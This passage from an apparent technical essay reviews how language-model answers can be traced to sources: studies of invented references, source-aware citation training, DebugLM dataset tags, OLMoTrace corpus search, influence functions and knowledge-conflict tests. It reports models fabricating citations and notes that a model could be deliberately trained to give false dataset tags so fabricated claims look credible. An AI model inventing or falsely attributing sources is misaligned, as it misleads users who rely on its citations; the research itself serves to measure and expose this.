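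The system also has to abstain when it should, and a good score may not show whether it did. *The Hallucination Dependence Index* tested models on 119 lung-cancer cases, with and without the evidence for each case. A model can score low on the index either by refusing to answer without the evidence or by giving similar content in both conditions, so the test also measures how much the content overlaps. GPT-5.4 mini's overlap was only 3.2%, so its low score came from refusals.

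Training can encourage such refusals. Letitia Parcalabescu, of the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a method in which one player gives a model a passage that supports the right answer and another gives it a passage with the relevant evidence removed. The model must answer in the first case and abstain in the second, without knowing which player supplied the passage.

Even a strict gate has to let some pretrained knowledge through unsourced, because the authorising component also relies on such knowledge to read the documents. If it needed a document for the meaning of every word, it would need further documents to interpret that one, and it could never authorise anything. The Cornell annotators make a similar exemption.

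An agent can also act on an unsourced belief without stating it. Asked to plan a visit for the tower's seventieth anniversary, it might book tickets for 2032 without ever writing that the tower dates from 1962, and a gate on its statements would not block the booking. To prevent this, the designer would have to apply the rule to every plan and every call to other software, and require the agent to state the facts each one depends on.

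## Training a model to cite its own training documents

A Limited Memory Language Model looks facts up in a database, so the software can log which entry it used. Other researchers leave the facts in the weights and train the model to name the training document each fact came from. An agent using such a model could ask it when the Space Needle was built and which document gave that date, then record both answers.

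An ordinary model can't reliably name its sources. Its weights don't record which training document a fact came from, so it writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by predicting likely words. Even when the reference is real, the model may not have learned the fact from it. Suppose an encyclopedia article dates a tower to 1962 and cites a history book. A model can learn both the date and the book's title from the article. It may then give the book as its source, even though its training data contained no page of it.

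### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references that two OpenAI models had supplied for short literature reviews. Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's cited works that did not exist. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) describes another early test, in which error rates fell from over 70% to under 50% as models improved. GPT-4o invented references more often on less familiar subjects, at 6% for major depression but 28–29% for conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

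Newer models still invent references when they can't search the web. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and only 31.8% of responses were correct in every detail. Fifty of the passages had been published with an invented reference, so there may have been no right paper to find. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to answer about half the time, which seems sensible, but 21.3% of the references it gave were invented.

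When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal and year were nearly always right, but the list of authors was right only about half the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically correct and the others were invented. This may be because many texts name the first author and shorten the rest to "et al."

GPT-5.5 is among the better models at producing real references. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked it for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 papers. They matched 78.3% of these references to real publications at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. Some of the rest may also be real, since a search can miss works that exist.

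A real reference may still not support the claim. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used a set of research questions to check whether a model's references were real and whether they supported its claims. Without web search, GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode gave a faulty reference for 28.1% of claims, and for 73.8% the cited work did not support what the model wrote. Search reduced these figures to 6.4% and 51.6%. Fan and colleagues also treat a verified word-for-word quotation as evidence that the model is drawing on the cited document. This evidence is weak when other pages copy the text, because the model could have learned the words from any of them.

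Training models to use search tools may lead them to invent more references when those tools are missing. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) reports that recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models cite far more than their 2025 predecessors and invent more references when tested offline. It conjectures that the models learned to cite while they had a search tool and continue to do so without one.

Some of these references end up in print. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 citations to works that don't exist. Later models may train on those papers, though Topaz and colleagues found that models rarely repeat a published fake reference and usually make up a new one.

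### Putting identifiers in the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to cite the pretraining document that supports its answer. They continued pretraining a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 short documents about invented people, with an identifier in the text of each document. One document might state that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams, give facts about three other people, and carry the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the four surnames. The researchers then used half of the documents to train the model to answer questions and add an identifier, and tested it on the other half. Software restricted the model to identifiers that existed in the corpus.

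When the identifier appeared only once, at the end of a document, the model answered questions well but usually cited the wrong document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that it had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to its individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, although it made the training text about 80% longer. With this repetition, the model ranked the right identifier first for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly, or 39.8% when the identifiers were random numbers. Guessing among 100,000 documents would almost never succeed, so the model had learned many of the links.

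Copying each fact into several other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Citations improved only when the researchers made extra copies of each document with its sentences in a different order. The date of a famous tower appears on many web pages, which should make it easy to learn without making any one source easier to name.

In this experiment, a correct identifier names a contributing source, because the people were invented and each fact appeared in exactly one original document. Real facts seldom appear in only one document, so a correct identifier may not name a contributing source.

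### Cite Pretrain

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved the experiment to real text. Their corpus of about 390 million tokens combines Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents. Each document's identifier is its title, and a language model wrote new titles where the originals were missing or duplicated. The trained model receives a question q, with no documents, and should return

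f(q) = ⟨(s₁, C₁), …, (sₘ, Cₘ)⟩, with every Cₖ ⊆ T

Here each sₖ is a statement, Cₖ is the set of titles cited for it, and T is the set of all titles in the corpus. Software enforces the last condition by letting the model write only titles from T inside a citation, so the model can't invent a reference, but it can still cite the wrong document. The lock in Agent Zero's memory has the same limit.

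The simplest training method, passive indexing, puts the title after each stretch of text. It teaches the model to estimate p(t | c), the probability of title t given a long passage c in its original wording. Citing its own answer requires a quite different skill, estimating p(t | q, s), the probability of the title given a question q and a short statement s in new words. After many repetitions of the invented documents, a passively trained model named the right title for 74.6% of full documents but only 6.0% of its own answers.

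Active indexing trains the model on questions and answers that other language models write from the documents. It works in two directions:

- From source to fact, the question names a document and asks about something in it, such as why, according to "Space Needle", Seattle built the tower.
- From fact to source, the question requires information from two to four documents, and the answer gives a title after each claim. It might compare the ages of the Space Needle and the Eiffel Tower and cite an article for each date.

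Together these added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original corpus. All the models then trained briefly on questions with cited answers.

Huang and colleagues used four test sets. ASQA has questions that need long answers based on Wikipedia, and ELI5 has open-ended questions from Reddit with web pages as sources. For both, another model judges whether each cited document supports its claim. SciQAG has short questions about scientific papers, and RepliQA has questions about the invented documents. For these two, a citation counts as correct only if it names the document the question was written from. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct.

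| Model and training | ASQA | ELI5 | SciQAG | RepliQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, passive | 17.1 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 3B, active, both directions | 23.9 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 10.5 |
| 7B, no indexing | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 7B, passive | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 7B, active, source to fact | 26.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 12.6 |
| 7B, active, fact to source | 31.4 | 28.0 | 30.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B, active, both directions | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |
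| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not tested |

The largest gain, 30.2 percentage points, is on SciQAG with the 7-billion-parameter model. Answer quality on that test hardly changed, from 65.7 to 66.6 out of 100, so the model had learned to cite without learning much more science. On every test, though, over two-thirds of the model's citations were still wrong. That figure slightly overstates the errors, because in a separate check on RepliQA, 7% of answers cited another document that also supported them. GPT-4.1's scores of zero are less informative than they seem, because it was not restricted to the known titles and could not have known those that a language model had made up for web pages.

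Adding more generated text helped, and on RepliQA precision was still rising when the added text reached 16 times the original number of tokens, whereas repeating the documents with their titles gave no benefit. Larger models also did better, and a 14-billion-parameter version reached 40.9% on ASQA and 30.8% on RepliQA.

Huang and colleagues checked whether the model was guessing titles that sounded right. They ranked all 6,822 RepliQA titles by how closely each resembled the question and answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. A model trained only on RepliQA had 55.9% precision where the correct title was an obvious match and about 40% where it was not, so it had learned more than the titles. It could still be matching an answer to the document with the most similar content, which would usually find a supporting source whether or not the model had learned the answer there.

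The generated questions also create a provenance problem, because much of what the model learns about a document now comes from another model's account of it. One published example cites Wikipedia's article on the director Jack Arnold for the claim that the television series *Alias Smith and Jones*, which ran from 1971 to 1973, aired in the 1950s. A model that learned this mistake could wrongly cite the article as the source of it.

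### DebugLM and the name of the dataset

A developer may need to know only which dataset taught a model to respond in a certain way. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, give every dataset a tag and train the model on each example in two forms. One is the ordinary question x and response y. The other has a debug marker before the question and the dataset's tag z after the response. The training loss is

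L = L(y | x) + β · L(y, z | marker, x)

where β sets how much the tagged form counts. In normal use the model just answers. When a developer adds the marker, it answers and then writes a tag.

The researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on five datasets: invented authors (TOFU), medical conversations (ChatDoctor), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), unsafe requests (BeaverTails) and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge (WMDP). They measured how often the tag was right on questions held out of training. For comparison, they trained a 1-billion-parameter classifier to predict the dataset from the response alone.

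| Method | Llama, all datasets | Qwen, all datasets | Llama, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebugLM's own tag | 95.9% | 95.7% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| Separate classifier | 98.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Mo and colleagues present the classifier as an upper bound and are pleased to come close to it without running a second model. But the classifier's success is a problem for provenance, because it identifies the dataset correctly more often than the model does without access to the weights that produced the response. A score of 96% therefore can't show that the model has access to the history of its own answer, since it could have learned what text from each dataset looks like, as the classifier did.

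The WMDP results make this reading more likely. Qwen answered 77.1% of the WMDP questions correctly before this training and 78.2% afterwards, so most of its correct answers probably came from its original pretraining. But the model had no tag for things it already knew. It gave every question the WMDP tag, and the experiment counted every tag as right.

Mo and colleagues tried to rule out reliance on style by turning the medical and misconception questions into multiple-choice questions with two options and telling the model to reply with a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset most of the time, while the comparison methods became much less accurate. This shows that DebugLM wasn't relying on format alone, since WMDP was the only multiple-choice dataset in training and a model that relied on format would have chosen WMDP's tag. But the comparison was unfair because the other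 methods received only the response, which was now a letter such as "A", while DebugLM also had the question. A fair test would give the classifier the question too.

DebugLM also scored 100% on newly written questions about TOFU's invented authors. Those names appear in no other dataset, so the model could have chosen the right tag just by recognising a name. DebugLM did beat the classifier when an answer needed facts from two tagged sources, by 99.6% to 95.8% with Llama. An answer counted as correct if both tags appeared somewhere in ten sampled responses, and DebugLM's score fell to 82.1% when the sampling had almost no randomness.

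Recognition may be good enough for a developer who wants to find the data behind a harmful behavior, because a dataset full of similar responses is a reasonable place to look. The developer can also put a dataset's tag in the prompt, and the model will then refuse nearly all questions like those in the dataset while answering others. This is a quick way to stop using a bad source, but it leaves the knowledge in the weights. Qwen would also refuse the WMDP questions that it could answer before it trained on WMDP.

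### Whether the cited document contributed

When a model cites the article "Space Needle" for the date 1962, the citation is another claim from its weights. The model learned both the title and the date in training, and it has no separate record to check either against. Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing ties titles to facts so closely that a reproduced title "simultaneously evidences both data lineage and factual entailment", but their results don't support this. On a general-knowledge quiz, a small Llama model with no indexing gave the right answer 34.7% of the time and the right Wikipedia title 59.6% of the time. Wikipedia titles are usually the names of things, so a question about the Space Needle practically contains the title. In the reverse case, a model correctly dated the last game of a basketball season in Copenhagen, then cited the general article on the city, which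 doesn't mention the game.

Indexing can also attach a title to something the model already knew. Qwen had probably learned a great deal from Wikipedia, and from pages that copy it, before Huang and colleagues trained it to cite particular articles. The same procedure could teach it to cite a guidebook published last week as the source of a date it learned years ago. If a developer swapped the titles of two documents, the model would learn to cite the wrong one for each. Mo and colleagues warn that somebody could deliberately train a model to give false tags so that fabricated claims look credible.

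Testing whether a model cites the document it learned a fact from requires controlling where each fact appears. Suppose two invented documents describe the same tower, but only one gives its date. An experimenter trains one model on this pair and another on a pair in which the date has moved to the other document. If both models cite the same title for the date, their citations depend on topic. If the citation moves with the date, it depends on which document contained the fact. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) provides a suitable dataset, an invented encyclopedia that includes look-alike documents with the crucial facts removed. The paper uses it to test an outside program that ranks documents by how well they support a model's response, but the dataset could also be used to test a model's own citations.

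Passing that test still wouldn't be enough when several documents give the date. The experimenter would also need to teach a model the date from one document, index a second document that repeats it, and see which one the model cites. A document's contribution can be measured directly by retraining the model without it and checking whether the answer changes. Retraining takes a lot of computing time (the longest training run in *Cite Pretrain* took 320 GPU hours for a small model), and the answer may not change if other pages contain the same fact. Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect without retraining.

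An agent can still use a learned citation as a suggestion of where to look. If it opens the article and finds 1962 there, it can record the article as a supporting source. If it can't open the article, the date and the citation both depend on the assumption W, that the weights are right, so withdrawing W removes both.

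## Tracing an answer back to the training corpus: OLMoTrace and influence functions

A learned citation comes from the same weights as the answer, but anyone with the training corpus can look for the answer's source from outside the model. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the corpus for the words of the answer. Influence functions estimate how the answer would have changed if a particular document had been left out of the training data.

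### Searching the corpus for the model's words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds the parts of a model's response that also occur word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, that data amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for every response would take far too long, so the system uses an index built in advance.

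The index is a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position in the text to the end, and the array lists all the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. If the whole corpus were "the tower opened the fair", the sorted suffixes would be:

1. fair
2. opened the fair
3. the fair
4. the tower opened the fair
5. tower opened the fair

Suppose the model writes "the tower opened in 1962". In alphabetical order, this falls between entries 3 and 4. Because the list is sorted, one of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the model's text. Entry 4 shares "the tower opened", so that is the longest match from the first word. The system runs the same search from every later word in parallel. Each search halves the remaining list at every step, so a corpus of trillions of tokens takes only about 40 steps.

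The complete procedure has five steps:

1. Find every maximal matching span, which is a stretch of the response that occurs in the corpus and isn't part of a longer stretch that does. In the example, "tower opened" drops out because "the tower opened" contains it. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence or begin or end inside a word.
2. Keep the rarest spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
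3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each span, choosing at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans, and merge passages that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight. The search query is the user's question together with the model's response.

The system measures a span's rarity by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. In an invented example, "one", "of" and "the" make up 0.2%, 2% and 4% of the corpus, so "one of the" scores 0.002 × 0.02 × 0.04, or 1.6 in a million. "Space" makes up 0.01% and "needle" 0.0002%, so "space needle" scores 2 in ten billion. A lower score means a rarer span, so the system would keep "space needle" first, even though it is shorter. Liu and colleagues had earlier ranked spans by length, which turned up less relevant documents.

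Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds per response in a test on 98 conversations, where responses averaged 458 tokens. A language model then rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the top documents scored 2 or 3, meaning they were at least on the right topic.

### A match for the Space Needle

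In one published example, an OLMo model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace found the whole phrase in the training data. The user can open the matching documents and, for most pretraining pages, find the original web address. An agent with this tool could therefore cite a real document from the model's training data that gives the date.

However, Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace returns as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it. A matching page may not support the claim, since the phrase could appear in a list of popular misconceptions. The page also may not have caused the claim, because the search uses only the response and the corpus, not the model's weights. OLMoTrace would return the same documents if a person had typed the sentence or the agent had copied it from a web page it had just read.

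Short matches are especially weak evidence of copying. In another example, the model solved a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one line of the calculation, ending in "= 210", in the training data. The model may have reproduced that line, but it could easily have written the same line while working out the answer itself, because a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens contains a great many short calculations.

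Exact matching also misses many pages that express the same information in different words. The event in Seattle is usually called a World's Fair, and a page with that spelling matches the model's sentence only as far as "1962 World". A page that says "Seattle opened its famous tower in 1962" hardly matches at all. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, make the same objection for code, where a model may copy a program but rename its variables. Their tool tolerates such changes because it first retrieves 100 similar pieces of code and then compares them in detail.

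The number of matches does not measure the number of independent sources. Liu and colleagues note that many documents occur more than ten times in the pretraining data, so all ten results for a span may be copies of one page. When it was released in 2025, OLMoTrace covered three OLMo models and searched the data from every stage of their training.

### Leaving one document out

Influence functions start from a question about cause: how would the model's answer change if it had trained on everything except document z? The leave-one-out effect of z on a test sentence z′ is

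I(z, z′) = ℓ(w₋z, z′) − ℓ(w, z′)

Here w is the weights after training on all n documents, w₋z is the weights after training without z, and ℓ is the loss. If the test sentence is "The Space Needle dates from 1962", a positive value means the model would assign the sentence a lower probability if trained without z, so z supported it.

An exact answer takes a separate training run for every document. Influence functions avoid this by considering a very small change in how much z counts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation. Let w(ε) be the weights that minimise

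(1/n) · Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + ε · ℓ(w, z), with the sum running over all n documents

Setting ε to 0 gives the original weights, and setting it to −1/n removes z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

dw/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A document can move the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the data puts up little resistance there. To estimate the effect of removing z, multiply this expression by −1/n and by the gradient of the test sentence:

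I(z, z′) ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(w, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(w, z)

The method of Garima and colleagues uses the same two gradients but omits H⁻¹.

A model with a single weight can show how the formula works. Let w be the model's estimate of the year the Space Needle was built. Pages A and B give 1962, page C gives 1965, and the loss on each page is ½(w − year)². The average loss is lowest when w is the mean, 1963, and H is 1. At that w, the test loss, measured against 1962, is 0.5, and its gradient is 1.

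| Page removed | Page's gradient | Change in loss from the formula | Estimate after retraining | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1962) | 1 | +0.33 | 1963.5 | +0.625 |
| B (1962) | 1 | +0.33 | 1963.5 | +0.625 |
| C (1965) | −2 | −0.67 | 1962 | −0.5 |

The formula correctly identifies A and B as support for 1962 and C as evidence against it. The sizes it gives are wrong because removing one of three pages is a large change. With thousands of pages, they would be much closer to correct.

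Suppose that page C also gives 1962. The estimate is then exactly 1962, so every gradient is zero and every page has zero influence. This correctly answers the leave-one-out question, because any two pages are enough without the third. But removing all three would leave the model with no date. Doyle found the same defect in the attempt to define reasons from an ordering of beliefs. An agent's pretrained beliefs often have this kind of repeated support, since famous dates, for example, appear on thousands of pages.

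### Why the formula is only a rough guide

For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. Nobody can store a matrix that large, let alone invert it. The method also requires a separate gradient for each training document, with one number per weight.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) made the calculation practical with a method called TrackStar, described in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TrackStar compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers by random projection and estimates the curvature from the results. After correcting the gradients for curvature, it scales them all to the same length so that documents with unusually large gradients don't rank first for every question. The stored gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes. K-FAC, another way to approximate the curvature, treats each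 layer of the network separately and represents its curvature with two much smaller matrices.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train a language model that far, and the loss of a neural network is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the usual fixes make H invertible but move the result away from the leave-one-out effect. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, therefore interpret an influence score as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of what retraining without it would do. Even an exact leave-one-out experiment is imperfect, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance.

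### Stating a fact and influencing the model

To test TrackStar, Chang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages from the whole corpus with each of TrackStar, BM25, and Gecko, which searches by similarity of meaning. Another model judged whether the passages stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

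| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Plain keyword search was much better at finding supporting sources, while TrackStar found passages that had a larger effect on the model. Many of those passages didn't state the fact. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top result was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. That passage may have strengthened an association between the name and Ethiopia. For a Dutchman's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. Other results were noise, such as a podcast announcement returned for the fact that Cadillac was formed in Detroit. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) add in *Concept Influence* that computing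 influence from a single test sentence favours texts with similar wording.

The measure of influence needs some caution because an extra training step shows what the finished model would learn from a passage, which may differ from what it learned from that passage during pretraining. If the model learned the date of the Space Needle from a page early on, that page's gradient may since have shrunk to almost nothing. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts. The measure also suits TrackStar, which scores passages by the product of two gradients, because that product approximates the effect of one training step.

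Keyword search did better in another experiment with a similar measure. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and had it write sentences about particular subjects. One training step on the top ten passages retrieved with BM25, a keyword search method, changed the probability of a sentence by 57.0%, compared with 8.9% for TrackStar's top ten and 8.8% for passages chosen at random. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because this one left out one of TrackStar's corrections and counted rises and falls alike, but TrackStar's advantage evidently depends on the setting.

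Larger models have produced mixed results too. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) computed influence for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the full corpus for one question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents. They used 40 factual questions per model. A document containing the answer was among the 500 most influential for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's.

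These percentages are hard to interpret. The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so it may not have included the documents from which the model learned a fact. The larger model's questions were also more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. The researchers had also chosen questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and a document with the right answer can hardly be the source of a wrong one. For provenance, it is more useful to know that the answers often appeared in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese, because OLMoTrace could not match an English sentence to a Spanish page, even if the model had learned the fact there.

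### Retraining without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues designed an experiment to establish which documents a model had learned a fact from, which neither of the earlier experiments did. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the relevant sentences. If only the first model knows a fact, it presumably learned it from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

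The researchers used facts such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" from a benchmark called BEAR. The benchmark words each fact in three ways, and the model has to rank the right answer first among the candidates, about 32 on average, in all three. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on two corpora, a sample of openly licensed text called Common Corpus and the English Wikipedia. They used only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten sentences.

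For every such fact that the full model knew, they removed all sentences that contained both names. They also removed sentences with just one of the names, unless that name was very common, because deleting every mention of France, for example, would have changed the corpus too much. They then trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the full corpus | 5.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
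| Facts considered | 601 | 3,221 |
| Sentences removed | 891,011 (0.6%) | 2,349,171 (1.2%) |
| Facts known by the full model | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Facts known by the filtered model | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts known by the full model only | 52 | 261 |

Removing the evidence had surprisingly little effect. The full Wikipedia model got about 660 of the facts right, and the filtered model still got roughly 400 of those right. Some evidence probably remained under names the filter missed. The filtered model could also have guessed some answers correctly, because the test was multiple-choice.

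The filtered model gained about 160 facts that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. With Warsaw gone from the corpus, for example, the model may choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic where it previously chose Warsaw. The two models also saw their training data in different orders, and the researchers trained only one pair per corpus. If chance or competition produced the gains, it may have produced some of the 261 losses too. Training a second full model in a new order would show how many facts change without any filtering.

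For the facts that only the full model knew, the researchers then tested whether influence methods could find the removed sentences among 5 million others. They ranked sentences by how much more they supported the right answer than a wrong one. At best, both names appeared in 35% of the top ten sentences for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse in this comparison, where the right and wrong statements differ only in the answer, but improved substantially when the researchers ranked sentences by the right statement alone.

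With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names, while 19% contained both. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length. Some had only the relation, such as "capital of", with neither name or with a different answer.

The same methods worked better on grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the construction the researchers removed. Grammar also provides the best evidence that influential sentences can matter without containing what the model learned. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, Dai and colleagues retrained small models without the 60,000 most influential sentences, not counting those their filters identified as direct examples. In every case, accuracy fell further than when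 they removed similar sentences at random, and the median difference was about 12 percentage points.

Nobody has done this experiment for facts, so it is unclear whether the single-name sentences in the Wikipedia results taught the model something or merely resembled the question. The models were tiny, and Chang and colleagues found that influential passages state the fact more often as models grow. Still, on these results, an agent that recorded the most influential sentence as the source of a pretrained belief would usually record one that doesn't state the belief.

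### Beliefs that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 received further training on distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One example gave the distance to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No example named the country or mentioned a city within 2,000 kilometres. When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, where it was and what people ate there, the model gave answers that fitted Paris more often than chance would explain.

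The model drew this conclusion without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the distances in the prompt, the model did worse, which suggests it had worked out the location during training. In other experiments, models learned the bias of a coin from individual flips and a mathematical function from examples of its output. The ability was unreliable, and the model failed to learn some functions at all, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

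An ordinary provenance record has no good entry for "City 50337 is Paris". The model saw about 5,000 statements about the city, each with its own source, but no single statement is the source of the conclusion. De Kleer's labels could in principle represent the support, since they list every minimal set of assumptions that is enough for a belief. But if any three of the statements were enough to fix the location, the label would need about 21 billion sets. Removing any one statement would leave the belief in place, so each statement's leave-one-out influence would be close to zero. The only practical record would name the whole dataset, as DebugLM's tags do.

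A model could learn the Space Needle's opening date in a similar way. Suppose one document says that the tower opened for Seattle's World's Fair and another says that the fair took place in 1962. Neither gives the tower's opening date, but a model trained on both might produce it. Doyle's system would store both statements as the justification for the date, but nothing in training records that the model combined them.

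A model that correctly answers that the Space Needle is 73 years younger than the Eiffel Tower may have learned the two dates from documents and the subtraction from thousands of unrelated sums. For simple mathematics questions, Ruis and colleagues found that the most influential documents seldom contained the answer, even when it was present in the sample. Many instead showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers, and a document that helped with one question tended to help with others of the same type. Such documents contribute to the answer about the towers, but they can't be cited as sources for either tower's age.

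Models also give right answers when they have seen no relevant evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues, who found that models recalled some facts even though no sentence in the corpus matched both names. Christoph and colleagues attributed this partly to what the models had learned about related facts, and partly to a general preference for common answers. If most of the towers in a corpus date from the 1960s, a model may guess 1962 for one it has never encountered. (A sentence can also mention both names in a form that the search doesn't recognise, so some of these cases may have ordinary sources.)

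The training data causes a lucky guess of this kind but provides no evidence for it. Tracing the guess would produce a list of pages about other towers, and recording them as sources for this one would be misleading. The agent should record that the model guessed, but the answer "1962" looks the same whether the model learned it from fifty pages, inferred it from two, or guessed it from a pattern.

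So a pretrained belief often has no single source. Gurioli and colleagues reached the same conclusion about code, and restricted their tool to exact copies and copies with renamed variables. They say that when the resemblance is looser, the model may have adapted one program or generalised from many, and no unique source can be defined. A provenance field that accepts only one document would force an agent to choose arbitrarily among fifty pages that state the same date, or to name one of two documents when the belief depends on both.

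### Who can run these methods

Both methods need the training data, which most major developers keep secret, so only those developers could attempt either method on the models inside most agents. OLMoTrace doesn't need the weights, so a developer could run it on a closed model and return only the matching passages. The agent's owner would then have to trust the developer to search the complete corpus. Influence functions also need the weights and enough computing power to calculate a gradient for every document searched.

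Full access may not be enough if another model wrote some of the training text. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on model-written text adds a second layer of unknown sources. OLMoTrace might lead from "1962" to a page that an older model wrote from its own weights, and the owner would need that model's training data to trace the date further.

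## When the document and the weights disagree: conflict experiments and unused citations

Few agent owners can search their model's training data. A simpler way to find out whether an answer came from the weights is to put a document in the prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training, then check which of the two the answer matches. Researchers call this contradiction a knowledge conflict. If a page in the prompt dates the Space Needle to 1974 and the model still answers 1962, the date didn't come from that page, even if the answer cites it.

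### Two early results

In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues introduced entity substitution to research on question answering. They replaced the right answer in a passage with a wrong one. For example, a page about the Space Needle would say 1974 wherever it had said 1962, with the rest unchanged. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models in that study ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and the models accepted that answer about 96% of the time when they saw no other source. When passages in the prompt disagreed, the models tended to follow the one that matched their weights.

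Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference between the two studies to coherence. A page with one altered date may still mention that John F. Kennedy was president when the tower opened, which gives the model a reason to doubt 1974. A passage written around the wrong date contains no such clue. This is plausible, but the studies were three years apart and used different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not vary coherence directly.

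Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, came closer to a test. They replaced a one-sentence false claim with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it, and all 31 open models they tested became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Length alone doesn't explain this, because adding unrelated prose about plant cells made some models more likely to follow the false claim and others less likely.

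### What makes one source win

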